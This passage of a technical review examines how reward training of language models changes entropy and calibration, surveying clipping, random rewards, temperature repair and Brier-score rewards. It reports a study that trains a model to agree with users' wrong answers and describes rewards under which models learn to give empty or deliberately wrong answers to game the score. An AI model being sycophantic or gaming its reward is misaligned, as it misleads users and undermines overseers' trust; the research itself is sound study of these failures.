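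They then trained models only on problems with a chosen number of successes. Training only on problems with no successes raised pass@256 above the starting model's on difficult benchmarks, while problems with higher success rates tended to cause larger declines. A wrong answer earned −1 and the algorithm did not subtract a group average, so a problem with no successes still produced an update. That update could only lower the probability of the wrong answers the model had just given, leaving more for answers it had not tried. The same correctness reward could therefore raise or lower pass@256, depending on which problems produced the updates.

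The full run is still consistent with the within-reward claim. The loss grew during training, and KL probably did too, since there was no KL penalty. But the comparison is by epoch, so it does not show how much the model lost per unit of KL. Chen, Zheng and colleagues also note that they used a single training set and models of about 7 billion parameters.

### Why clipping has an effect when the reward is random

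When a coin flip scores each answer, a rare token is as likely to get a positive advantage as a common one. Over many flips, the upward and downward pushes on each token cancel, and the covariance formula predicts no change in entropy on average. Clipping upsets this balance by blocking some pushes but not the opposite ones.

Park and colleagues work out the direction of the effect. For random rewards and an update by natural policy gradient, the change in entropy at a given point in the text is approximately proportional to

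p·(S_low − H) − q·(S_up − H)

Here p is the probability that the current model's next token is one that has fallen below the lower limit, and S_low is the average surprisal of such tokens. q and S_up are the corresponding quantities for tokens above the upper limit. The entropy H is the average surprisal of all the model's tokens. If the tokens beyond the limits are rarer than average, both brackets are positive, so lower clipping raises entropy and upper clipping reduces it. They derive a similar formula for ordinary policy gradient.

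The tokens that pass the limits usually have low probabilities, because language models tend to put most of their probability on one next token. A token can reach the upper limit of 1.2 times its starting probability only if it starts below 0.833. A token that starts at 0.95 would need a probability of 1.14, which is impossible. A dominant token also can't easily fall by 20% in a few small updates, but a token with a probability of 0.001 needs to lose only 0.0002.

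Upper clipping therefore mostly blocks increases in the probability of rare tokens, while random rewards continue to cause decreases. Rare tokens lose probability overall, and entropy falls. Lower clipping protects rare tokens because it mostly blocks decreases in their probability. If the model spread its probability widely, both common and rare tokens could reach the clipping limits, and we could not tell from this argument whether entropy would rise or fall.

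The theorem that makes this precise covers only a single update from one sampled token, in a model that stores a separate score for every token in every context. The sampled token must be the dominant one, and for a vocabulary of 150,000 tokens, its probability must be at least about 98.7%.

In Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, Park and colleagues found that the most likely token had a probability of at least 99% at 63% of positions before RLVR and at 86% after 360 training steps. The theorem's condition on the dominant token therefore holds at roughly two thirds of positions at the start, and at more of them as the model's output distribution narrows. At the remaining positions, the evidence for the same effect is experimental.

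The most direct test used checkpoints of a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model trained with correct rewards. Each checkpoint received an ordinary update and was then copied four times. The next update used a different setting for each copy: no clipping, lower clipping only, upper clipping only, or both. Averaged over 18 such comparisons, lower clipping raised entropy by 0.0005 to 0.0006 and upper clipping reduced it by about 0.0015. With both, entropy was about 0.0009 lower than with no clipping. These are the effects of a single update out of the many in a training run.

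### Entropy under coin-flip rewards

Park and colleagues also trained Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct on school mathematics problems, setting the reward for each answer by coin flip. They sampled eight answers per problem, made 16 updates from each batch, and used no KL penalty. Entropy fell with both clipping limits at the usual 0.2, and rose when they removed only the upper limit.

Entropy also fell under equal clipping limits in small Llama and OLMo models. It fell in the Qwen model too when the chance of a reward was 30% or 70%, or when the reward came from a normal distribution. Adding a KL penalty with β = 0.001 did not change the direction of either clipping effect. In the random-reward runs with this penalty, the starting model was already optimal, so training moved it away from the optimum.

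As a control, Park and colleagues gave the same training to a model with random weights, which assigns nearly equal probability to every token. Its entropy varied by less than 0.0001 over 30 epochs, which they take as evidence that clipping needs a concentrated distribution to affect entropy. The control is weaker than it looks, because a nearly uniform distribution already has almost the maximum possible entropy, and small changes in probability there barely change entropy, whatever causes them. Park and colleagues also had to tighten both clipping limits to 0.02 because the model almost never reached the usual ones.

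Chen, Li and colleagues ran a similar experiment on a larger model, Qwen2.5-Math-7B, using competition mathematics problems from the DeepScaleR dataset. They used a group size of 16, a batch size of 128, a sampling temperature of 1, a learning rate of 5 × 10^−7 and a KL coefficient of zero. Entropy fell steadily with clipping at 0.2 and rose with clipping switched off.

Clipping had this effect even though it acted on only about 0.1% of tokens, and never more than 0.2%. Chen, Li and colleagues estimate that the unclipped part of the training signal was at least 17 times as large as the correction from upper clipping. But when the reward is a coin flip, the unclipped updates point in random directions and mostly cancel, while the corrections consistently favour the same kind of token.

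They also explain why entropy can rise when nothing is clipped. Suppose a question has two possible answers, and random rewards are equally likely to push the log-odds up or down by 1. If the model starts at 50/50, either push makes it more certain, and entropy falls from 0.693 to 0.582. If it starts at 90/10, a push towards certainty lowers entropy from 0.325 to 0.166, but a push the other way raises it to 0.542, so entropy rises on average, to 0.354. For small pushes, entropy rises on average when the likelier answer has a probability above about 82%, and falls below that.

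The general version of this result uses a measure of how lopsided the model's distribution is. Chen, Li and colleagues estimated this measure from 64 sampled answers to each of 500 questions. For 358 of the questions, the distribution was lopsided enough for random updates to raise entropy, which is consistent with the rise they observed. Park and colleagues' formula omits this effect because it keeps only terms proportional to the learning rate, and the effect is proportional to the learning rate squared.

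Chen, Li and colleagues also calculate that, at their settings, upper clipping should outweigh this effect and make entropy fall. The calculation is only illustrative, because it treats an answer as a single token and depends on an assumed minimum token probability, which they set at one in ten million here but one in a million in another calculation.

Switching clipping off can make training unstable. A Llama model distilled from DeepSeek-R1 improved from 65.6% to 76.6% on the MATH500 benchmark during 100 steps of unclipped training on random rewards, then deteriorated sharply around step 150 when its updates became too large. Researchers dispute whether random rewards improve accuracy. Shao and colleagues reported large gains in Qwen-Math models, but Wu and colleagues suspected that those models had memorised test questions. Oertell and colleagues found no consistent gain, while Chen, Li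 and colleagues found gains in stronger models from other families.

Under random rewards, too, accuracy did not consistently rise as entropy fell. When Chen, Li and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on harder problems with clipping, entropy fell but accuracy fluctuated without improving much. In one unclipped run on those problems, accuracy improved while entropy rose. Cui and colleagues fitted their law to informative rewards, so these runs don't refute it in its original setting, but they show that lowering entropy is not enough to make a model more accurate.

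### Why neither the reward nor the distance is enough

The clipped and unclipped runs on Qwen2.5-Math-7B started from the same model and used the same data and coin-flip reward, so the reward cannot explain why entropy fell in one run and rose in the other.

Neither Chen, Li and colleagues nor Park and colleagues report the KL their models reached. The within-reward claim can still be checked against these runs, because every run starts at a KL of zero and a model whose entropy has changed must have a KL above zero. If entropy loss grew with KL, entropy would have fallen in both the clipped and the unclipped runs. Entropy rose without clipping, which is a counterexample to the within-reward claim, at least for entropy under random rewards.

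The missing KL figures are a serious gap for the equal-distance claim. Without them, these experiments can't show whether a coin-flip reward reduces entropy as much as a correct reward does at the same distance. One set of runs shares a β of 0.001, but equal β does not mean equal KL.

Clipping does not fully explain the loss of diversity, since Song and colleagues found a loss without it. In Park and colleagues' experiments, removing only the upper clipping limit made entropy rise under random rewards in a 1.5-billion-parameter model, but entropy still fell under correct rewards in a 3-billion-parameter model. The comparison is not exact because the models differ in size, but it suggests that a correct reward itself lowers entropy. Park and colleagues attribute this to the suppression of wrong reasoning.

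The no-information claim therefore holds for only some algorithms. Under the usual equal limits, a reward that carries no information lowers entropy in every pretrained model these two groups report on. Without the upper limit, it can raise entropy. The random-reward experiments measured only entropy and did not test whether the models' answers became more alike in meaning or their probabilities less reliable.

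Correct rewards may also act partly like random ones. GRPO gives every token in an answer the same advantage, so a correct reward is probably close to random for the many tokens that don't affect whether the answer is right. Upper clipping could therefore narrow the model's choice of those tokens during ordinary training. If so, part of the entropy loss seen with correct rewards comes from the algorithm, and a more accurate reward would not remove it.

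## Why probabilities become less reliable after reward training

The random-reward experiments did not show whether the models' probabilities had also become less reliable. A model that loses entropy tends to put more probability on its most likely answers, but this makes its probabilities less reliable only if those answers are not correct correspondingly more often. Testing this requires knowing the correct answers, which KL and entropy do not take into account.

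### Calibration and expected calibration error

A model is well calibrated if it is right on 70% of the answers to which it gives a probability of 0.7, 90% of those to which it gives 0.9, and so on. Expected calibration error (ECE) summarizes any mismatch in one number. To compute it, researchers group answers with similar confidence, find the gap between average confidence and accuracy in each group, and average the gaps, weighting each group by its size. The table shows this calculation for 1,000 hypothetical answers.

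| Confidence group | Answers | Average confidence | Accuracy | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5–0.6 | 200 | 0.55 | 50% | 0.05 |
| 0.7–0.8 | 300 | 0.75 | 65% | 0.10 |
| 0.9–1.0 | 500 | 0.95 | 80% | 0.15 |

The ECE is 0.2 × 0.05 + 0.3 × 0.10 + 0.5 × 0.15 = 0.115. This model is overconfident in every group, but ECE uses the absolute value of each gap, so an underconfident model could have the same score.

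A model can have a low ECE even when its confidence is uninformative. *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense, 2026) gives the example of a model that assigns 0.7 confidence to every answer and is right 70% of the time. Its ECE is zero, but its confidence doesn't help identify which answers are wrong. Researchers measure how well confidence does this using AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen right answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one. AUROC is 0.5 when confidence is uninformative and 1 when it separates right and wrong answers perfectly. It depends only on how answers rank by confidence, so raising every confidence without changing the order leaves it the same.

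ECE also depends on how researchers group the predictions and whether they count only the model's top answer or every option. This makes ECE figures from different papers hard to compare, so the ones below are most useful for comparisons within a single paper.

### Three ways to read a model's confidence

The simplest measure of a model's confidence on a multiple-choice question is the token probability of each answer letter. This works less well for open questions, because "Paris", "It's Paris" and "The capital of France is Paris" are different strings with the same meaning.

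Measuring confidence by agreement among sampled answers avoids this problem. A researcher asks the model the same question 50 times, groups the answers by meaning, and takes the largest group's share as the model's confidence in that answer. If 35 of the 50 answers mean Paris, the confidence is 0.7.

The model can also state its confidence in words, as in "I am 80% sure". This is the only one of these signals that most users see. The statement is ordinary generated text, so it need not match the probabilities the model assigned to its answer.

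Reward training can affect these signals in different ways. Making likely answers even likelier raises both token probabilities and agreement. Stated confidence may rise because the reward favours a confident tone. Leng and colleagues found that reward models often score confident responses higher whether or not they are correct (cited in Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense, 2026, *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses*). This rise in stated confidence would come from the reward target, and could occur even if the probabilities of the answers hardly changed.

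### Different errors at the same distance

Suppose a model faces many two-option questions. On each one it gives its favoured answer a probability of 0.7, and it is right on 70% of them, so its ECE is zero. Training then cubes both probabilities and rescales them to sum to one:

0.7³ / (0.7³ + 0.3³) = 0.343/0.370 = 0.927

The model's top answer to each question is unchanged, so its accuracy is still 70%, but its confidence is now 93% and its expected calibration error (ECE) is 0.23. The KL divergence from the starting model is 0.157 nats per question.

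The model could also move 0.157 nats in the opposite direction, lowering the probability of the originally favoured answer to 0.43. It would then favour the other answer with a confidence of 0.57 but be right only 30% of the time, giving an ECE of 0.27. The sharpened model is also overconfident, but it still favours the answer that is more likely to be right.

The table adds two cases in which training improves calibration. "Favoured" means favoured before training.

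| Probability of favoured answer before | How often that answer is right | Its probability after | KL(π‖π0), nats | ECE before | ECE after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.70 | 70% | 0.93 | 0.157 | 0 | 0.23 |
| 0.70 | 70% | 0.43 | 0.157 | 0 | 0.27 |
| 0.70 | 95% | 0.93 | 0.157 | 0.25 | 0.02 |
| 0.93 | 70% | 0.70 | 0.227 | 0.23 | 0 |

The two models that go from 0.70 to 0.93 have the same probabilities as each other both before and after training, so their KL and loss of entropy are also the same. Yet ECE rises by 0.23 for one and falls by 0.23 for the other. The models differ only in how often the favoured answer is right. KL compares a model's probabilities before and after training, but calibration also depends on how often its answers are right, so the change in calibration can't be calculated from KL alone.

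The distance a model moves in training limits how much its calibration can worsen. By Pinsker's inequality, no answer's probability can change by more than √(KL/2). If a model choosing between two options starts out perfectly calibrated, its ECE after training can't exceed the average change in probability, so a KL of 0.157 nats allows an ECE of at most 0.28. Both harmful moves in the table come fairly close to that limit. At 0.01 nats, the limit is 0.07. These limits hold only when the KL and the ECE are measured on the same questions. A small KL averaged over a wide range of prompts could still include a large change on the few that matter.

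### Why a correctness reward favours overconfidence

Imitation training penalises a model by −log of the probability it gave to the right answer. If the model in the example puts probability q on its favoured answer, the average penalty is

−0.7·log q − 0.3·log(1 − q)

The expected log loss, −0.7 ln q − 0.3 ln(1 − q), is 0.611 at q = 0.7 and 0.838 at q = 0.927. It is lowest at q = 0.7, so further imitation training would move the sharpened model back towards calibration. The increase of 0.227 equals the KL in the other direction, KL(π0‖π), because the starting model's probabilities match the true frequencies.

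If the reward is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, a model that gives its favoured answer with probability q earns an average reward of 0.7q + 0.3(1 − q). This is 0.58 at q = 0.7, 0.67 at q = 0.927 and 0.70 at q = 1, so the reward keeps rising until the model is certain. With a KL penalty of weight β, the optimal policy multiplies the original odds of the favoured answer by exp(0.4/β). This raises q from 0.7 to 0.927 when β is about 0.236, and q approaches 1 as β approaches zero.

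This calculation assumes that the model cannot learn which questions it gets wrong. If training does teach it something about those questions, its accuracy rises, which justifies some of its new confidence. A coin-flip reward doesn't favour sharpening, but upper clipping might still sharpen the model. The extra confidence would then be unjustified, because the model would have learned nothing.

*Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts* (Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues, 2025) extends the argument about imitation from single letters to the meanings of whole answers. Suppose that whenever 70% of a model's samples share a meaning, that meaning is right only 60% of the time. The model could then lower its average penalty by slightly reducing the probability of every string with that meaning. The paper proves that a model is perfectly calibrated over meanings exactly when no such adjustment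 would lower the penalty.

The next step in the argument is an assumption, supported by partial proofs, that pretraining finds such improvements when they are easy to learn. This one is also assumed to be easy if the model can predict, before it writes anything, how likely its answer is to have each possible meaning. The model can probably do this when asked for the capital of France, but it often can't for a long mathematics problem, because it has to work through the reasoning first.

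Nakkiran and colleagues tested calibration in more than 650 experiments on models with 0.5 to 72 billion parameters, using trivia, factual and mathematics questions. They sampled 50 answers per question and measured how often the answers agreed. Nearly all the pretrained models were well calibrated when they answered in a word or a sentence, including models with under a billion parameters. Instruction-tuned models were often miscalibrated, and usually overconfident. Their theory gives no reason to expect calibration after reward training, but it doesn't prove that calibration must suffer.

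Pretrained models that reasoned step by step on mathematics were underconfident instead. On school mathematics problems, their most common answer was almost always right but accounted for well under 100% of the samples. This resembles the case in the table where the favoured answer is right 95% of the time. Moderate sharpening would improve such a model's calibration, even though the same KL would worsen calibration in a model that answers directly.

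### GPT-4 and repair by temperature

The best-known evidence of harm to calibration is a pair of plots in the *GPT-4 Technical Report* (OpenAI, 2023). They compare GPT-4's confidence in each answer letter with its accuracy on part of MMLU, a multiple-choice test covering 57 subjects. Confidence generally matched accuracy before post-training but matched it significantly less well afterwards, although RLHF barely changed the average exam score (73.7% before, 74.0% after). The plots cover only the beginning and end of post-training, so they can't separate the effect of RLHF from that of any supervised training. The report also gives no KL divergence.

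OpenAI's report is still unusual in covering calibration. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense looked at the public reports for recent releases from nine model families, including GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.5 Flash, and found no calibration results. The newer evidence therefore comes mostly from smaller open models.

Eight months before the GPT-4 report, researchers at Anthropic had found that this kind of miscalibration could be largely reversible. *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* (Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues, 2022) mainly studied pretrained models, but it also tested models trained with RLHF to be helpful and harmless. These looked very miscalibrated, but raising the temperature to 2.5 largely fixed the problem on each of three evaluations.

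A temperature of T raises every probability to the power 1/T and rescales the results. In the two-option example, training cubed the probabilities, so a temperature of 3 takes the cube root and restores 0.7. This correction works without any information about individual questions. If a temperature of 2.5 corrected the Anthropic models' probabilities, their RLHF acted roughly like raising the starting model's probabilities to the power 2.5, which would turn a well-calibrated 0.7 into 0.89.

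The following example gives a reason to expect reward training to act roughly like lowering the temperature. Suppose a model's favoured answers on three groups of two-option questions are right 60%, 70% and 90% of the time, and the model initially gives them those probabilities. Training on correctness with β = 0.236 raises the probabilities to 0.78, 0.93 and 0.996. Applying a temperature of 3 then brings them back to 0.60, 0.70 and 0.87, so a single temperature nearly restores all three, even though training did not exactly cube the probabilities.

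Temperature can't repair a change in which answer the model favours, because raising probabilities to a positive power never changes their order. In the case where the originally favoured answer fell to 0.43, the model now gives 0.57 to an answer that is right 30% of the time. That confidence stays above 0.5 at any temperature, so the ECE can't fall below 0.2. A single temperature also fails if training sharpens some topics but not others. A temperature of 3 would restore the sharpened questions to 0.7 but cut a 0.7 on the other topics to 0.57.

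Adjusting the temperature repaired the Anthropic models' calibration on those three evaluations, which suggests that RLHF had mostly sharpened their existing ranking of answers. Kadavath and colleagues warn that more intensive reinforcement learning might distort calibration in ways that temperature can't fix. *Restoring Calibration for Aligned Large Language Models* (2025) found that temperature scaling also improved calibration in models trained with DPO, but that further fine-tuning for calibration reached a lower error.

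### Whether reward training or SFT does the damage

Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense compared the pretrained and post-trained versions of six open models from the Llama 3.1, Qwen3 and Gemma 3 families on MMLU. The table shows their ECE results averaged over the six models. The post-trained models used the chat format, which lays out text as messages between a user and an assistant. For "Probability of 'true'", the researchers showed the model an answer, asked whether it was correct, and recorded the probability of the word "true".

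| Source of confidence | Pretrained | Post-trained |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of the answer letter | 0.06 | 0.22 |
| Probability of "true" | 0.10 | 0.29 |
| Stated percentage | 0.39 | 0.61 |
| Stated level, from "very low" to "very high" | 0.34 | 0.50 |

Calibration worsened for every source, although pretrained models started with well-calibrated token probabilities and poorly calibrated stated percentages. The stated percentages scored so badly partly because the researchers asked about all four options, three of which are always wrong. A model that claimed 100% confidence in every option would have an expected calibration error (ECE) of 0.75 on this test, and the post-trained 4-billion-parameter Gemma model reached 0.71. Other researchers have found stated confidence to be better calibrated than token probabilities in instruction-tuned models, so which source is better calibrated may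 depend on the test.

The chat format caused some of the error. The models' average confidence in an answer rose by 16 to 27 percentage points, depending on the confidence measure, when the answer appeared in the assistant's message instead of the user's. The answer and the model's weights stayed the same. Calibration therefore depends on how someone asks for the confidence as well as on how far training has moved the model.

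The six models had been trained with both SFT and reward training, so the comparison can't show which was responsible. Studies that separate the two disagree. *On the Calibration of Large Language Models and Alignment* (2023) found that instruction tuning significantly damaged calibration, especially when it lasted longer or used poorly distributed synthetic data. Three subsequent epochs of RLHF caused no significant further harm. In contrast, Nakkiran and colleagues compared three related 7-billion-parameter models and found that the pretrained and SFT versions were better calibrated than the one also trained with DPO.

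The choice of SFT examples may explain part of the disagreement. Imitation calibrates a model to the text it imitates, so a model trained on text from a narrow synthetic source can match that text well and still be overconfident on MMLU. Karouzos and colleagues suggested a similar cause for the loss of diversity in Olmo 3. RLHF might also have had little effect in the 2023 study because the model was already overconfident or because it moved only a short distance.

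In *Know When You're Wrong*, Xie, Liu and Yao (2026) trained Qwen3-4B-Instruct in three ways on the same data, which covered seven tasks as well as questions about whether the model's own answers were right. Average expected calibration error (ECE) fell from 0.163 in the starting model to 0.034 with SFT, 0.135 with GRPO and 0.117 with DPO.

ECE improved under both GRPO and DPO. AUROC fell from 0.806 to 0.785 under DPO but barely changed under GRPO, so the abstract's claim that both methods degraded the reliability of confidence holds only for DPO, and only by AUROC. Xie and colleagues attribute the lower ECE to better accuracy. The GRPO figures fit this well, since accuracy rose by 2.4 percentage points and ECE fell by 0.028. The run is a modest counterexample to the within-reward claim, because the model must have moved some distance and its calibration improved. However, the starting model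 had already been through reinforcement learning and was badly overconfident, so its calibration had plenty of room to improve.

The sharpened distribution of that starting model also left few answers with intermediate confidence, so changing a confidence threshold had little effect. Xie and colleagues built a system that looked up documents whenever confidence in an answer fell below a chosen threshold. Raising the threshold from 0.1 to 0.9 increased the share of questions that triggered a lookup from 25% to only 31% with the starting model, but from 1.6% to 83.5% after SFT.

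*Decoupling Reasoning and Confidence* (2026) reports that, in mathematics, confidence rises and overconfidence gets worse during RLVR. The models tested had ECEs above 0.3. But RLVR does not degrade every confidence signal. In *Post-Training Shifts Confidence*, Li, Du and colleagues (2026) trained versions of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct with SFT, RLVR and distillation from a larger model, then measured how concentrated each model's next-token distribution was at different points in its reasoning.

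Before any reasoning, the RLVR model tended to be more confident on problems it would fail than on those it would solve. Its confidence predicted success with an average AUROC of 0.32, compared with 0.59 for the starting model. After reasoning, its confidence helped identify correct answers. Taking a vote among only the most confident 10% of finished answers raised the RLVR model's accuracy from 57.4% to 62.8%, while the same filter lowered the SFT model's from 59.8% to 54.4%. These tests measure ranking, not ECE, but they make it hard to describe the effect of RLVR as a uniform sharpening that depends only on distance.

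### Deeper entropy collapse and greater overconfidence

The most direct evidence linking lost entropy to poorer calibration comes from Jin, Gao and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Entropy in Reinforcement Learning for Large Reasoning Models*. They trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with GRPO on about 17,000 mathematics problems and controlled its entropy by adding an entropy bonus to the objective. Three runs gave the bonus a weight of 0.002, 0.001 or zero. A fourth used −0.001, which penalised entropy and so encouraged it to collapse.

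Before training, right answers generally had a higher average log-probability per token than wrong ones. Ordinary GRPO raised the probabilities of both and narrowed the gap between them. This effect was strongest in the run that penalised entropy, followed by ordinary GRPO, the run with the smaller entropy bonus, and the run with the larger one. The four runs ranked in the same order for entropy collapse.

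This is good evidence that entropy and overconfidence move together under a correctness reward, but it is less clearly evidence about calibration. Average log-probability per token does not estimate the chance that an answer is right, so it can't be compared with accuracy as ECE requires. Average accuracy on five mathematics benchmarks also rose from about 20% to 45% during training, so some increase in confidence was justified.

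The narrower gap is also ambiguous, because log-probabilities can't rise above zero and so get closer together as a model approaches certainty. Suppose the tokens of right answers have a probability of 0.8 and those of wrong answers 0.6, with one alternative to each token. The gap in log-probability is 0.29. Cubing the probabilities and rescaling each pair to sum to 1 gives 0.985 and 0.771, which shrinks the gap to 0.24. Right answers still rank above wrong ones, and applying a temperature of 3 would restore the original probabilities.

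The main limitation for the distance claim is that Jin and colleagues ordered their runs by entropy and did not report the KL each one reached. All four runs also used the same correctness reward, so they can't show whether another reward would cause the same overconfidence at the same entropy. The results do suggest that a model can reach a given accuracy without losing so much entropy. A further run, which adjusted the entropy bonus to keep entropy near its starting level, averaged 45.4% on the mathematics benchmarks. Ordinary GRPO averaged 45.0% with less than a tenth of that run's entropy.

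### A reward for agreeing with wrong answers

If distance alone determined the damage, rewarding false answers should harm calibration about as much as rewarding true ones. *Calibration Collapse Under Sycophancy Fine-Tuning* (Sahoo, 2026) describes an experiment that could have helped to test this. It used GRPO to train Qwen3-8B on trivia questions in which the user suggested a wrong answer. The reward was 1 for agreeing with the user, −1 for contradicting the user and 0.2 for anything else, plus up to 0.5 for words such as "definitely". A control model was trained with SFT on the correct answers to the same 3,000 questions.

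Sahoo then measured ECE on 1,000 ordinary MMLU questions, using the probabilities of the answer letters.

| Model | ECE | 95% interval | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 0.097 | 0.075–0.126 | 55.6% |
| SFT on correct answers | 0.099 | 0.081–0.130 | 53.9% |
| GRPO for agreeing with wrong answers | 0.103 | 0.082–0.135 | 54.9% |

The sycophancy reward raised ECE by only 0.006. If the reward had no effect on calibration, a difference at least that large would arise by chance about 38% of the time. Sahoo says the result is not significant and uses "collapse" in the title to describe where the trend might lead.

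The experiment is too small to show that the reward was harmless. Each interval is more than eight times as wide as the difference between the two models, and Sahoo estimates that detecting an effect of this size would take 5,000 to 10,000 test questions. Each condition also had only one training run, so another run might have differed by more than 0.006 in either direction.

The model may also have changed very little. Before training, it corrected the user in two of three sampled conversations, and GRPO has few agreeing answers to reinforce when a model rarely agrees. Training lasted 750 steps with β at 0.1, and the paper doesn't report the KL divergence. If the model changed little, we would expect little damage under every version of the distance claim.

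The test also measured behavior that the reward did not directly target. Its MMLU questions contained no suggestion from a user, and it measured the probabilities of answer letters, whereas the bonus for confident wording applied to stated confidence. Training could have made the model much more confident when agreeing with users' mistakes without affecting this ECE. A better test would measure calibration with and without a planted suggestion, and compare the model with one trained on correct answers to the same KL divergence.

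Sahoo also tried to recalibrate all three models with matrix scaling, which fits a full set of weights between the four answer letters. Unlike temperature scaling, it can change the top-ranked letter, so it can correct a bias such as choosing A too often. It reduced the sycophantic model's ECE from 0.107 to 0.042 on the 800 questions not used for fitting. The SFT model reached 0.037, and Sahoo interprets the difference as a lasting effect of the reward. But the starting model, which had no sycophancy training, only reached 0.060, so the remaining error is not good evidence of damage from the reward.

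## Whether a different reward or penalty prevents the losses

Sahoo's reward for agreeing with wrong answers had little effect on calibration, perhaps because it changed the model so little. A more informative experiment is to reward the property that training usually damages. If the losses depended only on how far training moved the model, rewarding honest confidence or varied answers would prevent them no better than an ordinary reward that moved the model equally far.

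### Why a right-or-wrong reward gives no reason to report doubt

Suppose a model gives an answer that has probability p of being right, then states a confidence q. If the reward is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, the average reward is p whatever the value of q, so the model gets the same average reward whether it states certainty or says that it guessed.

A proper scoring rule is a formula for scoring probability forecasts that gives the best average score to someone who reports the true probability. The Brier score, for example, is the squared gap between forecast and outcome: (1 − q)² if the answer is right and q² if it is wrong. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, subtract this score from the correctness reward. The average reward, and its derivative with respect to q, are then

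p − p(1 − q)² − (1 − p)q²

2p(1 − q) − 2(1 − p)q = 2(p − q)

The derivative is zero at q = p, so the model does best by reporting its confidence honestly. Substituting q = p into the first line gives p², which grows with p, so it also does best by choosing the answer most likely to be right.

This reward can make stated confidence accurate, but it does not stop the token probabilities of the answers from becoming overconfident. In the two-option question from the discussion of calibration, the favoured answer is right 70% of the time. If the stated confidence is accurate, the favoured answer earns 0.49 on average and the other earns 0.09. The gap is 0.4, the same as under the right-or-wrong reward (0.7 against 0.3). With β at 0.236, the probability of the favoured answer therefore still rises from 0.7 to 0.93, as it does under the right-or-wrong reward. The model then correctly reports 70%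 confidence in an answer it gives 93% of the time.

### Training with a Brier term

Damani and colleagues trained the pretrained Qwen2.5-7B on 20,000 HotpotQA questions, using a version of GRPO with no KL penalty. Each question requires facts from two paragraphs. The researchers removed none, one or both of those paragraphs, so that some answers would be uncertain. The model reasoned, answered, wrote an analysis of its uncertainty and stated a confidence. They trained a second model with a reward for correctness alone and asked for its confidence only at test time. The table also includes a separate classifier that predicts whether the second model's answers are right.

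| Model | HotpotQA accuracy | HotpotQA ECE | Accuracy on six other datasets | ECE on six other datasets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 39.7% | 0.53 | 53.3% | 0.40 |
| Correctness reward | 63.0% | 0.37 | 53.9% | 0.46 |
| Correctness reward, with classifier | 63.0% | 0.07 | 53.9% | 0.24 |
| Correctness reward and Brier term | 62.1% | 0.03 | 56.2% | 0.21 |

The Brier term lowered accuracy on HotpotQA by about a point and almost eliminated the calibration error there. After training on correctness alone, nearly all stated confidences were between 0.9 and 1, and they didn't separate right answers from wrong ones at all (an AUROC of 0.50, against 0.69 with the Brier term). The classifier could still separate them fairly well using the same model's outputs, so those outputs contained evidence about which answers were wrong that the stated confidences didn't reflect.

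Most of the improvement came from the reward rather than the written analysis. Damani and colleagues tested this by adding the analysis to the correctness-trained model, which lowered its ECE only from 0.37 to 0.34. Removing the analysis from the Brier-trained model raised ECE from 0.03 to 0.09.

The two runs had equal amounts of training, not equal KL, but the Brier term can't have worked just by keeping the model closer to its starting point. A model that stays close to its starting point keeps roughly the same calibration error, and the model trained with the Brier term ended with far less. Better accuracy also explains little of the drop. On the six other datasets, accuracy rose by 2.9 points, which could lower ECE by about 0.03 if confidence stayed the same, but ECE fell by 0.19. Qwen3-8B showed the same pattern, with ECE on other datasets falling from 0.28 to 0.17 while accuracy rose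 by 2.8 points.

The within-reward claim is false for stated confidence, because the Brier-trained model moved and its calibration improved. The equal-distance claim could hold only if a single curve of calibration error against KL fitted both models, rising to the correctness-trained model's error and then falling to the Brier-trained model's, or falling first and then rising. Nobody has proposed such a curve, and it would give no reason to think that moving further does harm.

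The starting model did set a low bar for stated confidence, and an ECE of 0.21 on unfamiliar datasets is still large.

### Scoring rules that reward giving up

The correctness part of the reward is essential. With the Brier score alone, a model that reports its true probability p of being correct earns −p(1 − p) on average, but a model can earn the maximum, zero, by giving a deliberately wrong answer with zero confidence. When Damani and colleagues trained their correctness-trained model further with this reward, it learned to give empty or trivial answers. Its accuracy and ECE both fell to zero, so a model can apparently change drastically and still end up perfectly calibrated.

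Tan, Lin and colleagues (2026) work out which rewards avoid this incentive in *On the Effectiveness of Reward Functions in Reinforcement Learning for Confidence Calibration*. Let f(c) be the reward for a right answer given with confidence c, and g(c) the reward for a wrong one. Honest reporting is optimal if f′(c)/(c − 1) and g′(c)/c are equal and never positive. Trying to answer correctly is also optimal if a right answer earns at least as much as a wrong one as confidence approaches zero.

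Doubling the weight of the Brier term breaks the second condition. The average reward for an honest attempt becomes 2p² − p, which is below zero whenever p is less than a half, so on hard questions a deliberate error gets a higher reward. The logarithmic score, which adds log c for a right answer and log(1 − c) for a wrong one, is worse, because it favors a deliberate error whenever p is below about 0.65. Tan and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct with each reward on their own version of the altered HotpotQA questions, and the table gives the resulting accuracy.

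| Reward | Both key paragraphs present | One removed | Both removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correctness only | 62.7% | 42.5% | 21.0% |
| Correctness and Brier term | 63.2% | 41.8% | 20.3% |
| Correctness and doubled Brier term | 53.0% | 23.2% | 9.6% |
| Correctness and logarithmic score | 20.2% | 6.2% | 2.0% |
| Brier score only | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |

The two flawed rewards did proportionally more damage on the harder questions, as expected from the thresholds. But the incentive does not always take effect. When Damani and colleagues also tried the logarithmic score on HotpotQA, their larger model kept an accuracy of 59.5%. A sound incentive does not always prevent losses either. A hybrid of the Brier and logarithmic scores meets both conditions, but it cut accuracy from 53% to 33% when Tan and colleagues tested it on the easier problems of DeepMath, a set of difficult mathematics questions.

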